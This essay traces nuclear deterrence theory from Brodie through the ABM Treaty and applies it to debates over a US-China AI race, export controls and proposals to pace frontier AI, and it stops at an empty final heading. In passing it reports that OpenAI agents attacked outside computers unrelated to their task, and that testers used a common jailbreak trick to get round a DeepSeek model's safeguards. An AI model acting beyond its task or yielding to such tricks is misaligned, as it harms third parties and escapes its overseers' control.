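# Cold War nuclear deterrence as a model for the AI race and for AI deterrence

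## The nuclear strategy that the AI debate borrows

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making a rival expect nuclear retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union built their military policy around it for most of the Cold War. A fairly small circle of American academics and analysts worked out its logic between 1946 and the late 1970s, several of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. In the 2020s, people debating competition in artificial intelligence began to reuse that logic. Some use it to argue that democracies must build the most powerful AI first, others that great powers could use threats to deter one another from dangerous AI projects. Both groups rely on terms that had fairly exact meanings in nuclear strategy, some of them counterintuitive. For example, a missile defense can count as an offensive weapon,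 and a state can have good reason to want its enemy's missiles to be safe from attack.

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect that acting will fail or do it more harm than good. The political scientist Glenn Snyder separated these two mechanisms in a 1959 monograph. Deterrence by denial relies on defences that would make the act fail, such as a strong line of forts that an invader can see he will not get through. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens retaliation. With nuclear weapons, strategy shifted heavily towards punishment because nobody knew how to stop enough of them from arriving.

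### Retaliation as the purpose of armed force

The argument for deterrence by punishment is nearly as old as the atomic bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror built into it. The strategist Bernard Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the attacker need not fear retaliation, an assumption Oppenheimer had left unstated. An attacker that did have to fear it would gain very little by destroying the enemy's cities hours or days before losing its own, and even a guaranteed victory would not be worth the losses. Until then, Brodie wrote, the military establishment had existed chiefly to win wars: "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." He concluded that the first step in any American security programme was to guarantee the ability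 to retaliate in kind.

Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attacker, as was the attacker's belief in a good chance. He also thought that having more bombs than the other side would make relatively little difference, since the better-armed state would still suffer incalculable destruction. He listed monopoly as the most obvious case in which deterrence fails, because a state that alone has the bomb has no retaliation in kind to fear. The United States had such a monopoly in 1946. Brodie expected it to be short-lived, and he worried more about a later, concealed monopoly, which one state might gain by evading an international ban.

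### Forces that survive the first blow

By the later 1950s both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and most informed observers believed this made general war almost impossible. They usually described the situation with Oppenheimer's image of two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND paper that *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) attacked this view as wishful, writing that deterrence "is not automatic".

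Albert Wohlstetter argued that the United States was wrong to judge deterrence by whether it matched Soviet bombers and missiles, as it had hurried to do after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. One outdated bomb from an obsolete aircraft can destroy a great many modern jets if it catches them on the ground. Deterrence therefore depends on the force that would survive an attack and could still get through enemy defenses, which later writers call a secure second strike.

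Wohlstetter examined an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers stood at ten separate bases in very strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. Rovere's example sounds right because the reader imagines the ten bombs landing. Survival was also only one of six hurdles. A retaliatory force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the decision to retaliate, carry enough fuel to reach enemy territory, penetrate the air defences, and destroy its targets despite civil defence. An attacker can study all six hurdles and choose when to strike. The public record showed that American bombers flew about 31 hours a month, or four per cent of the time, although many people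 believed that a third of the force was always in the air and ready for combat.

The Soviet missile force of the early 1960s turned out to be much smaller than American forecasts of a "missile gap" had suggested, so Wohlstetter's alarm about those years looks overdone. His point about what to count still holds, but it can support quite different policies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 commentary that borrowed his title, drew the lesson that American strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". Others concluded that the aim should be safer forces on both sides.

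### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

Striking back after a nuclear attack does not undo the damage and may invite another attack, so a rival may doubt that a threat to retaliate will be carried out. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) treated this as the central problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Because a threat is meant to prevent an act rather than avenge it, the person making it has to show that he would be obliged to carry it out, or arrange matters so that he would want to. Schelling called this commitment, and it usually means giving up one's own freedom to back down. The standard example was the American troops in Europe, who served as a "trip wire". Their presence was supposed to convince Moscow that a war there would involve the United States whether or not Washington still wanted to fight when it began.

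This works less well for smaller provocations. Few people would believe that a government would deliberately begin a general nuclear war because the Soviet Union had closed the roads to West Berlin. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". The state raises the risk of war breaking out by accident, false alarm, panic or misunderstanding, rather than threatening to choose war, and leaves it to the other side to end that risk by giving way. You will not believe me if I say I will tip our boat over and drown us both, but you may if I start rocking it. If a state threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and its adversary goes ahead anyway, the odds are still nineteen to one that the state will escape that war.

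Brinkmanship, in Schelling's sense, means deliberately creating such a risk. He described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery further down, rather than a cliff edge where a leader can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. Nobody on the slope knows exactly how slippery it is. The tactic therefore works only if the danger is real, including for the side that creates it.

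Schelling also distinguished threats meant to stop a rival from starting something from threats meant to make it do something or stop doing it. He called the second kind "compellent". A driver who wants to keep another car from passing can park across the road and leave the other driver to decide whether to collide. If the other car is already in the way, the driver who wants it moved has to start toward a collision and keep going until the other driver complies. Compelling a rival is therefore harder than deterring it, and the difference matters when the rival has already begun the unwelcome activity.

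### When one state's safety is another's danger

Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, started from a different case, in which neither side wants to attack. In a security dilemma, what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, and they respond in kind. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states can rarely protect themselves without alarming other states. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also seize colonies and block trade, whatever the British intended.

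Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether offensive forces look different from defensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier and the forces look alike. A peaceful state then has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor, so its neighbours cannot tell which it is, and in a crisis it has the same reason to strike early. In the safest case, defence is easier and the forces look different, so a state can arm heavily without frightening anyone, and one that buys offensive weapons reveals itself as an aggressor.

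Europe before 1914 came close to the worst case, largely because its leaders believed that the attacker had a great advantage. Trenches and machine guns in fact favoured the defender, and Jervis remarks that if the generals had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory. Beliefs about a technology can therefore cause much of the harm before anyone has tested them. Evan Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, later qualified the optimistic part of the scheme. When defence has the advantage, peaceful and aggressive states alike will buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little about a state's intentions, and a state has to make large concessions to show that it means no harm.

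The dilemma can give even a frightened state two reasons to attack first, and they need different remedies. In a preventive attack, a state fights now because it expects to be weaker in five or ten years. Some American officials favoured such an attack on the Soviet Union while its arsenal was small. Jervis quotes Bismarck, who called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death". In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes first because it thinks its rival is about to strike. Schelling's example is a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left, but each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, so firing first looks like self-defence.

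### Why two secure forces are stable, and why a shield can upset them

Both men in that story can kill, but whoever shoots first may survive. Schelling made the same point about the revolver in the Old West. It let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so it rewarded the quicker draw. If each man were sure of living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first.

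When two nuclear states are in that position, the first cannot destroy enough of the second's forces to escape ruin, so it gains nothing by striking. The second can work this out, so it has less reason to fear a surprise attack. If a radar screen shows something ambiguous, it can wait instead of launching in case the signal is real. The first state knows that the second can wait, so it need not fear a panicked launch or try to strike before one. Each round of reasoning reduces the fear of attack, whereas for the man and the burglar each round increased it. Strategists call the result crisis stability, a situation in which neither side gains by attacking first during a crisis. The underlying condition, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first, is mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

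Schelling used an example to illustrate the role of missile numbers. Suppose a state can deter an attack only if 100 of its missiles would survive it. Each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's, and the attacker fires all its missiles at once.

| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker must fire | Attacker's missiles per defender's missile |
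|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over one half | just over 200 | 1 |
| 400 | just over three quarters | just over 800 | 2 |
| 800 | just over seven eighths | just over 2,400 | 3 |

Each time the defender's force doubles, the attacker must fire one more missile at each target. To leave fewer than *R* of the defender's *N* missiles, the attacker must fire more than *N* × log₂(*N*/*R*). A modest lead, or modest cheating on a treaty, could make a first strike work when forces are small, but it would take an enormous lead when they are large. So an arms race does not always make war more likely, and disarmament does not always make it less likely.

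Schelling called this picture greatly simplified, and one of its assumptions soon failed. Once a single missile could carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, it could destroy more than one missile on the ground, which made striking first advantageous again. Jervis thought that two sides relying on land-based missiles of that kind would recreate the dangers of the 1950s, when both had depended on vulnerable bombers. Missile submarines made striking first less attractive because they were hard to find and, at that time, probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets. Schelling suggested that Americans should perhaps not even wish to be the only ones with an invulnerable submarine, because a Soviet Union confident in its own forces would have one less reason to attack.

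A missile defence can weaken deterrence, even though it seems harmless, because it is worth most to the side that strikes first. Schelling illustrates this with figures. Suppose each side has 400 missiles and must be able to land 100 to deter the other. One side then builds a defence that stops three in five incoming missiles. It fails against a full attack of 400, because 160 still arrive. But if its owner strikes first with all its missiles and destroys half of the other side's force, only 200 are left to retaliate and 80 arrive, too few to deter. Jervis describes this as a reversal of common sense, in which offensive weapons are the ones that provide defence under mutual deterrence, because a state that could protect its own population from retaliation would be free to change the status quo by force.

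The other side will respond before that happens. In this example, it needs only 50 more missiles to restore its position, because 250 would then survive the attack and 100 would get through. In the 1960s, Robert McNamara advised against a nationwide American system for much the same reason in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. He expected the Soviet Union to respond with more offensive missiles, so the United States would be no less likely to be attacked and would lose about as much if it were.

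At the Glassboro summit in June 1967, McNamara also explained to a bemused Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising, according to the National Security Archive (2021). Three months later he made the argument publicly, describing a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon" in a speech summarised in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967).

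Five years later the two governments wrote the idea into law. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, came into force on 3 October 1972. Its preamble presents limits on defences as a way to curb the race in offensive arms and lower the risk of nuclear war. Each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, which had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a national shield. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each country thus left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through. Defending a missile field fits the theory well because it protects the ability to retaliate while leaving cities exposed.

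The arrangement lasted three decades. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* reports his argument that Washington and Moscow no longer needed to base their relationship on the ability to destroy each other, and that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue" states.

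### Deterrence or luck

No nuclear state attacked another with nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and scholars disagree about why. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist active in arms control, said in 1967 that mutual deterrence was an unpleasant code to live by but that it had worked, in remarks quoted by the National Security Archive. Sceptics give more of the credit to luck, and some of their evidence comes from deterrence theorists. Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were. Schelling warned that a state that creates a crisis and gets away with it learns little about the risk it took, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

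The absence of nuclear war during the Cold War does not show whether deterrence was robust or rather fragile, because peace was likely in either case. If the chance of nuclear war had been one per cent in every year from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, the world would still have had about a two in three chance of avoiding it. Anyone who recommends deterrence for another technology because it worked the first time is relying on a single case.

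### What the AI debate takes from it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. An essay on the nuclear comparison from the Modern War Institute at West Point uses a stricter definition, under which AI must surpass humans in every cognitive field. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in datacenters.

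Writers on AI borrow two separate ideas from nuclear strategy, often together: a reason to be first, and a way to live with a rival who is not far behind. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth quotes Donald Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins", then calls for both powers to slow down together and verify that the other is doing so. Trump's remark expresses the first idea, which descends from Brodie's exception, a monopoly whose owner need not fear retaliation, and from advocates of the hydrogen bomb who thought catastrophe nearly certain if the Soviet Union got it before the United States. Kluth's proposal is an example of the second, and draws on the later theory of secure forces, credible threats and agreed limits.

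Seeking a decisive lead is hard to reconcile with stable deterrence. The theory of stable deterrence treats a lead large enough to free one side from fear of retaliation as the danger, and a rival who sees such a lead coming has the classic motive for a preventive attack.

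## The argument that democracies should lead

Many people who know how dangerous a decisive lead can be still want the United States and its allies to have one in AI, because they expect an authoritarian government to take it otherwise. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it.
2. The state that leads in it will gain military and political power over the rest.
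3. An authoritarian government would use that power worse than a democratic one would.
4. A lead also buys time to make AI safe, and leverage for getting other states to accept limits.
5. Therefore democracies should lead.

The first three premises come from nuclear history almost unchanged. In 1939 a few refugee physicists feared that somebody would soon build an atomic bomb, that its owner could dictate terms to everyone else, and that the owner might be Hitler. The fourth is partly new, because AI developers still cannot reliably make very capable systems do what they intend. Nobody in 1945 needed a head start to solve such a problem with the bomb.

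The idea of using a lead as leverage has a discouraging nuclear precedent. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan at the United Nations to put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union insisted that the United States disarm first, and the talks failed. The American monopoly lasted four years without producing an agreement, and ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

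Someone who accepts only the first three premises might settle for parity, since a rival can't easily dominate a democracy that keeps level with it. Only the fourth premise gives a reason to seek a large lead.

### From essays to official policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularise the argument with "Situational Awareness", a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He compared this advantage to the one in the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of a couple of decades destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. He thought superintelligence could open a similar gap within a few years. He also wanted a comfortable lead for safety, because a country only a couple of months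 ahead would have no room to slow down at the most dangerous stage. He expected the US government to eventually run the development of superintelligence through something like a new Manhattan Project.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case that October in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He wrote that democracies needed "the upper hand on the world stage" when powerful AI arrived, and might turn their superiority into "a durable advantage" (extracts reproduced with a sceptical commentary in North, 2025). By "powerful AI" he meant a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

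Amodei's plan was an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and delay its adversaries by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use military superiority as the stick and, as the carrot, offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to any country that supported it, which he compared to Atoms for Peace. The adversaries, increasingly isolated, would eventually do better by taking the same bargain than by competing. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark quotes the passage at length, including Amodei's hope that the result might be an "eternal 1991", in order to attack it.

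The offer resembles Atoms for Peace more closely than the intended outcome does. Under that programme, which President Eisenhower announced in December 1953, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. The programme helped bring about the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. But the Soviet Union already had the bomb and kept building more, so the programme persuaded no country to leave the arms race. It also spread knowledge that some recipients later used for weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. North calls the programme a "damp squib" and notes that the military standoff outlived it. AI's benefits may also be hard to separate from its military uses.

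Official bodies soon took up the argument, mostly leaving out the concern for safety. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI its top recommendation. It defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence. It wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and datacenter companies, and the highest defence priority for their supplies. A month later, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, urged the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, co-wrote that paper and,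 within months, the proposal that great powers deter one another by threatening sabotage.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race", opened by describing a race for "global dominance". It argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits, and it compared this to winning the space race. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, as saying that "every month counts" because the American lead was only six to nine months.

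*2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, gives the fullest statement of all the premises together and sets out two scenarios. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. Allies align with the United States, the lead gives Beijing a reason to cooperate, and an "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China puts them to use faster, and it gains influence in poorer countries through its cheap datacenters.

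This is deterrence by superiority, the version that Wohlstetter's more hawkish readers preferred, and it doesn't require the rival to feel secure. But on safety, Anthropic's reasoning is almost the opposite of the Action Plan's. Anthropic considers a close race dangerous in itself, because companies under pressure release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. It also warns that calling the competition a "race" can mislead, since there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. President Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" depends on there being one.

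### Keeping the lead by restricting chips

Staying ahead has mostly meant denying China computer chips. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but too little compute. This limits how much AI they can train and run, and how many experiments they can perform to find more efficient methods. As AI takes over more of that research, a lead in compute should turn into a lead in methods and then into better models. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main chip designer, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Tarun Chhabra, an Anthropic executive, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that chips and chipmaking tools were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

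Some of the best evidence for this comes from Chinese executives. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, head of the AI company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, but a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business made a similar complaint in 2025.

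The export controls have changed often. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, restrictions on chipmaking equipment began as early as 2019. The United States added controls on AI chips in 2022 and tightened them in each of the next three years. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration capped exports of compute to most countries, and the Trump administration rescinded the caps within months. That December, although his government was committed to winning the AI race, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a fairly advanced chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

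Chinese companies have also found ways around the rules. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. A larger gap was that export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Alibaba and ByteDance could legally train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian datacenters. Anthropic also objects to distillation, in which one lab trains its model on the outputs of another's, in this case collected through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

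Anthropic wants the government to close these gaps, including remote access, and to spend more on enforcement. Chinese labs may soon lose the compute they rent abroad, according to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

The United States once tried something similar with uranium. From 1944, it and Britain bought nearly all the rich ore then known outside Soviet reach. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because it seemed to have so little uranium. The Soviet Union found enough in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and its own territory, and built a bomb in four years. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, fears a comparable result with chips, as controls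 push China to develop an independent industry that no later control could reach. This risk matters more the longer AI takes to transform national power. Anthropic replies that China's big chip programmes began years before the controls and have still not closed the gap. Leading chips also require machines that only one company in the world makes, which is harder to overcome than a shortage of ore.

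### Slowing down without falling behind

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. This is consistent with the argument that democracies should lead, because the lead makes a slowdown possible. The paper gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers unrelated to their task. Amodei thought that an extra year or two spent on making AI systems do what people intend could greatly reduce the chance of disaster.

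In his essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he thought democracies could slow only by the amount of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, he expected the Chinese projects to pull ahead, run the same risks with less care, and perhaps dominate democracies militarily.

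On this view, a lead provides time to work on safety. If the United States is nine months ahead, it has up to nine months for that work. A larger lead gives it more time, which is why the same essay that calls for American companies to slow down also calls for stricter chip controls and, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes, better protection against model theft and distillation.

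The budget may be larger than it looks, because Chinese labs advance partly by following American ones. ChinaTalk puts the American lead at about nine months, made up of seven months at public release and two more because American labs hold their best models back for longer. American labs also have roughly 16 times as much compute, which the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation lets Chinese labs make up half of that. If American labs kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have nothing newer to copy during that time, and the gap might hardly change.

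Cutting compute would also shorten the lead by less than one might expect. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds about equally to the lead, American labs that gave up half their compute would lose about a quarter of the 13 months, or a little over three months. These figures are rough, and there is little evidence behind the estimate of what distillation contributes. ChinaTalk also warns that copying is easiest in programming, where an AI agent's actions are visible even when its reasoning is hidden, and programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research. Still, the calculation undermines Sacks's inference that every month counts, because a follower that depends on the leader's work will slow down when the leader does.

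The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These goals are compatible if China slows down more. The difficulty is diplomatic, since the plan asks Beijing to cooperate on safety while Washington tries to hold it back. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to preserve a "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. Amodei's later steps with China range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, and he uses the SALT agreements of the 1970s as a model for a speed limit on self-improving AI. SALT capped missile launchers, which satellites could count, but nobody has yet found an equally visible sign of how fast an AI is improving its successor.

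Critics who care most about winning think that Amodei is giving the lead away. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes that view, and President Trump in effect did too when he rejected the idea. Amodei has since restated his limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November. The essay describes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. It asks for a law that would limit how quickly a new model may help to build the next. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own and has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. These delays are short compared with a lead of nine months.

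### What earlier fears of coming second were worth

Three times between 1939 and 1961, Americans concluded that a hostile power was about to get ahead of them in a decisive weapon, and at least twice they were wrong about how close that power was.

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists and a head start, and nobody outside could see what they were doing. But by 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and the project shrank to reactor research. Allied investigators confirmed this from papers they captured in Strasbourg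 in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project because the reason for it had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. The first bomb exploded two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States used the next two against Japan, which had no prospect of building one.

The history of the hydrogen bomb further supports the argument that democracies should lead. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to develop it, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who cheated. Senator Brien McMahon disagreed, writing to President Truman, "If we let Russia get the super first, catastrophe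 becomes all but certain." In January 1950 Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build it. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead.

This time the United States did have a rival, since Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman decided whether to pursue one. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness. The United States tested its first full device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in November 1955. Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, nevertheless argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that waiting would have been safe, because the American stock of ordinary atomic bombs would have deterred the Soviet Union in the meantime and the United States could have followed soon after a Soviet test. McMahon may therefore have judged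 Soviet intentions correctly but overestimated the danger of coming second.

The Americans were already ahead during the supposed missile gap. In 1958 their intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. The agencies' joint estimate in June 1961 was 50 to 100 launchers, though the Air Force argued for a higher figure. By September, after better photographs from the first spy satellites, they had lowered it to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational launchers, while the United States had several dozen missiles. The United States still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara acknowledged in his 1967 speech that with better information the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. By then the Soviet Union was hurriedly building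 up its own.

An advocate of leading can fairly answer that underestimating a rival is worse than overestimating one. Overestimating Hitler's physicists cost a great deal of money, but underestimating them might have lost the Allies the war. This is a good argument for investigating what a rival is doing and insuring against the worst. It is a weaker argument for continuing once the rival is known to be behind, as the Manhattan Project did after Strasbourg.

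### Whether China is the rival that the argument describes

China's AI is much easier to observe than Soviet missiles were. Anyone can test the models its companies release, and several groups estimate that they are about half a year behind. It is unclear what China would do with a lead, how soon it would act, and whether its government is even seeking AGI.

Ding thinks Anthropic is wrong to assume that a government could put a new AI capability into military use "in weeks, not years". He studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He also thinks China is worse than the United States at putting technology to use. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has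 large cloud companies. If he is right, near-equal models would not give Beijing the advantage in adoption that Anthropic's second scenario describes.

One of Ding's readers replied that Ding does not take seriously how fast AI might improve. Events since May have strengthened that reply. Ding joked that transformative AI is always two years away, but by September AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and was speeding up work on its own successors. His argument about adoption has held up better, because an army still has to buy equipment and retrain people however capable the software is. Cyberattack is probably the exception, since it needs almost no new equipment. Anthropic gives the example of its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. Firefox's developers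 used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built it first, Beijing would have had first use of it.

The claim that an authoritarian state's lead in AI would be worse is better supported where it concerns repression. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and those people can refuse. AI could do the watching without them, and the authorities in Xinjiang already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. But this is far from showing that AI would lead to repression everywhere. Ding cites two scholars of internet governance who compare such fears to the earlier belief that the internet would spread democracy, which also overestimated a technology's power over politics.

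Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, criticises Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while supplying a US military whose commander-in-chief it considers an aggressor. The argument for democratic leadership rests on a comparison with autocracies, so a democracy's misconduct does not refute it. But misconduct does make it matter which democracy leads, who within it controls the AI, and whether voters and courts could still restrain them.

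The safety record also only partly supports the argument. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These are large differences in preventing misuse, but they are weaker evidence about keeping control of the AI itself. In his September essay, Amodei credits US companies with "carefully preventing" such risks, but an American company's agents broke into outside systems in July, and he acknowledges that milder incidents occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

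### Whether racing creates the rival

In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start work on one too. Secrecy meant to keep Germany behind had helped alert the Soviet Union.

Tegmark objects to the entente on these grounds. He argues that if the West tries to win, China almost certainly will too, and both will then neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he thinks nobody knows how to control AGI, so both sides lose whoever finishes first. Bauschard adds a danger familiar from the theory of preventive war. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan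 or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became permanent.

Those who want democracies to lead answer that China was already competing. Its government had put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and its main industrial plans predate the American controls, just as Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb predated Truman's decision to develop one. This shows that American restraint alone would not have removed the rival, but American effort may still affect how fast a rival moves, as the missile build-ups of the 1960s suggest. Amodei, who wants Anthropic in front so that other companies will copy its safety practices, admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

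### How much of a lead, and in what

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but complains that nobody says what leading means. One country might have the best models while another has more robots, better cyber defences or more factories that use AI. A company might be first in September and second in October. He argues that a lead in capability matters only if it is large enough to change what one side can do to the other, and lasts long enough that the other cannot counter it in time.

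Anthropic defines the lead in terms of four areas of competition: the quality of models, their adoption at home, their spread abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It considers the first the most important and calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months in it. But it also says that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster, so that figure is not a sufficient measure. Bauschard's test makes the idea of a lead more concrete. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs power grids, a six-month lead gives defenders six months to fix them before an attacker has the same tool. Even a short lead is useful for that purpose, but it would not be enough to impose a political order on the world, as the entente was meant to do. The two aims call for very different degrees of urgency and risk.

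### The interests of the people making the case

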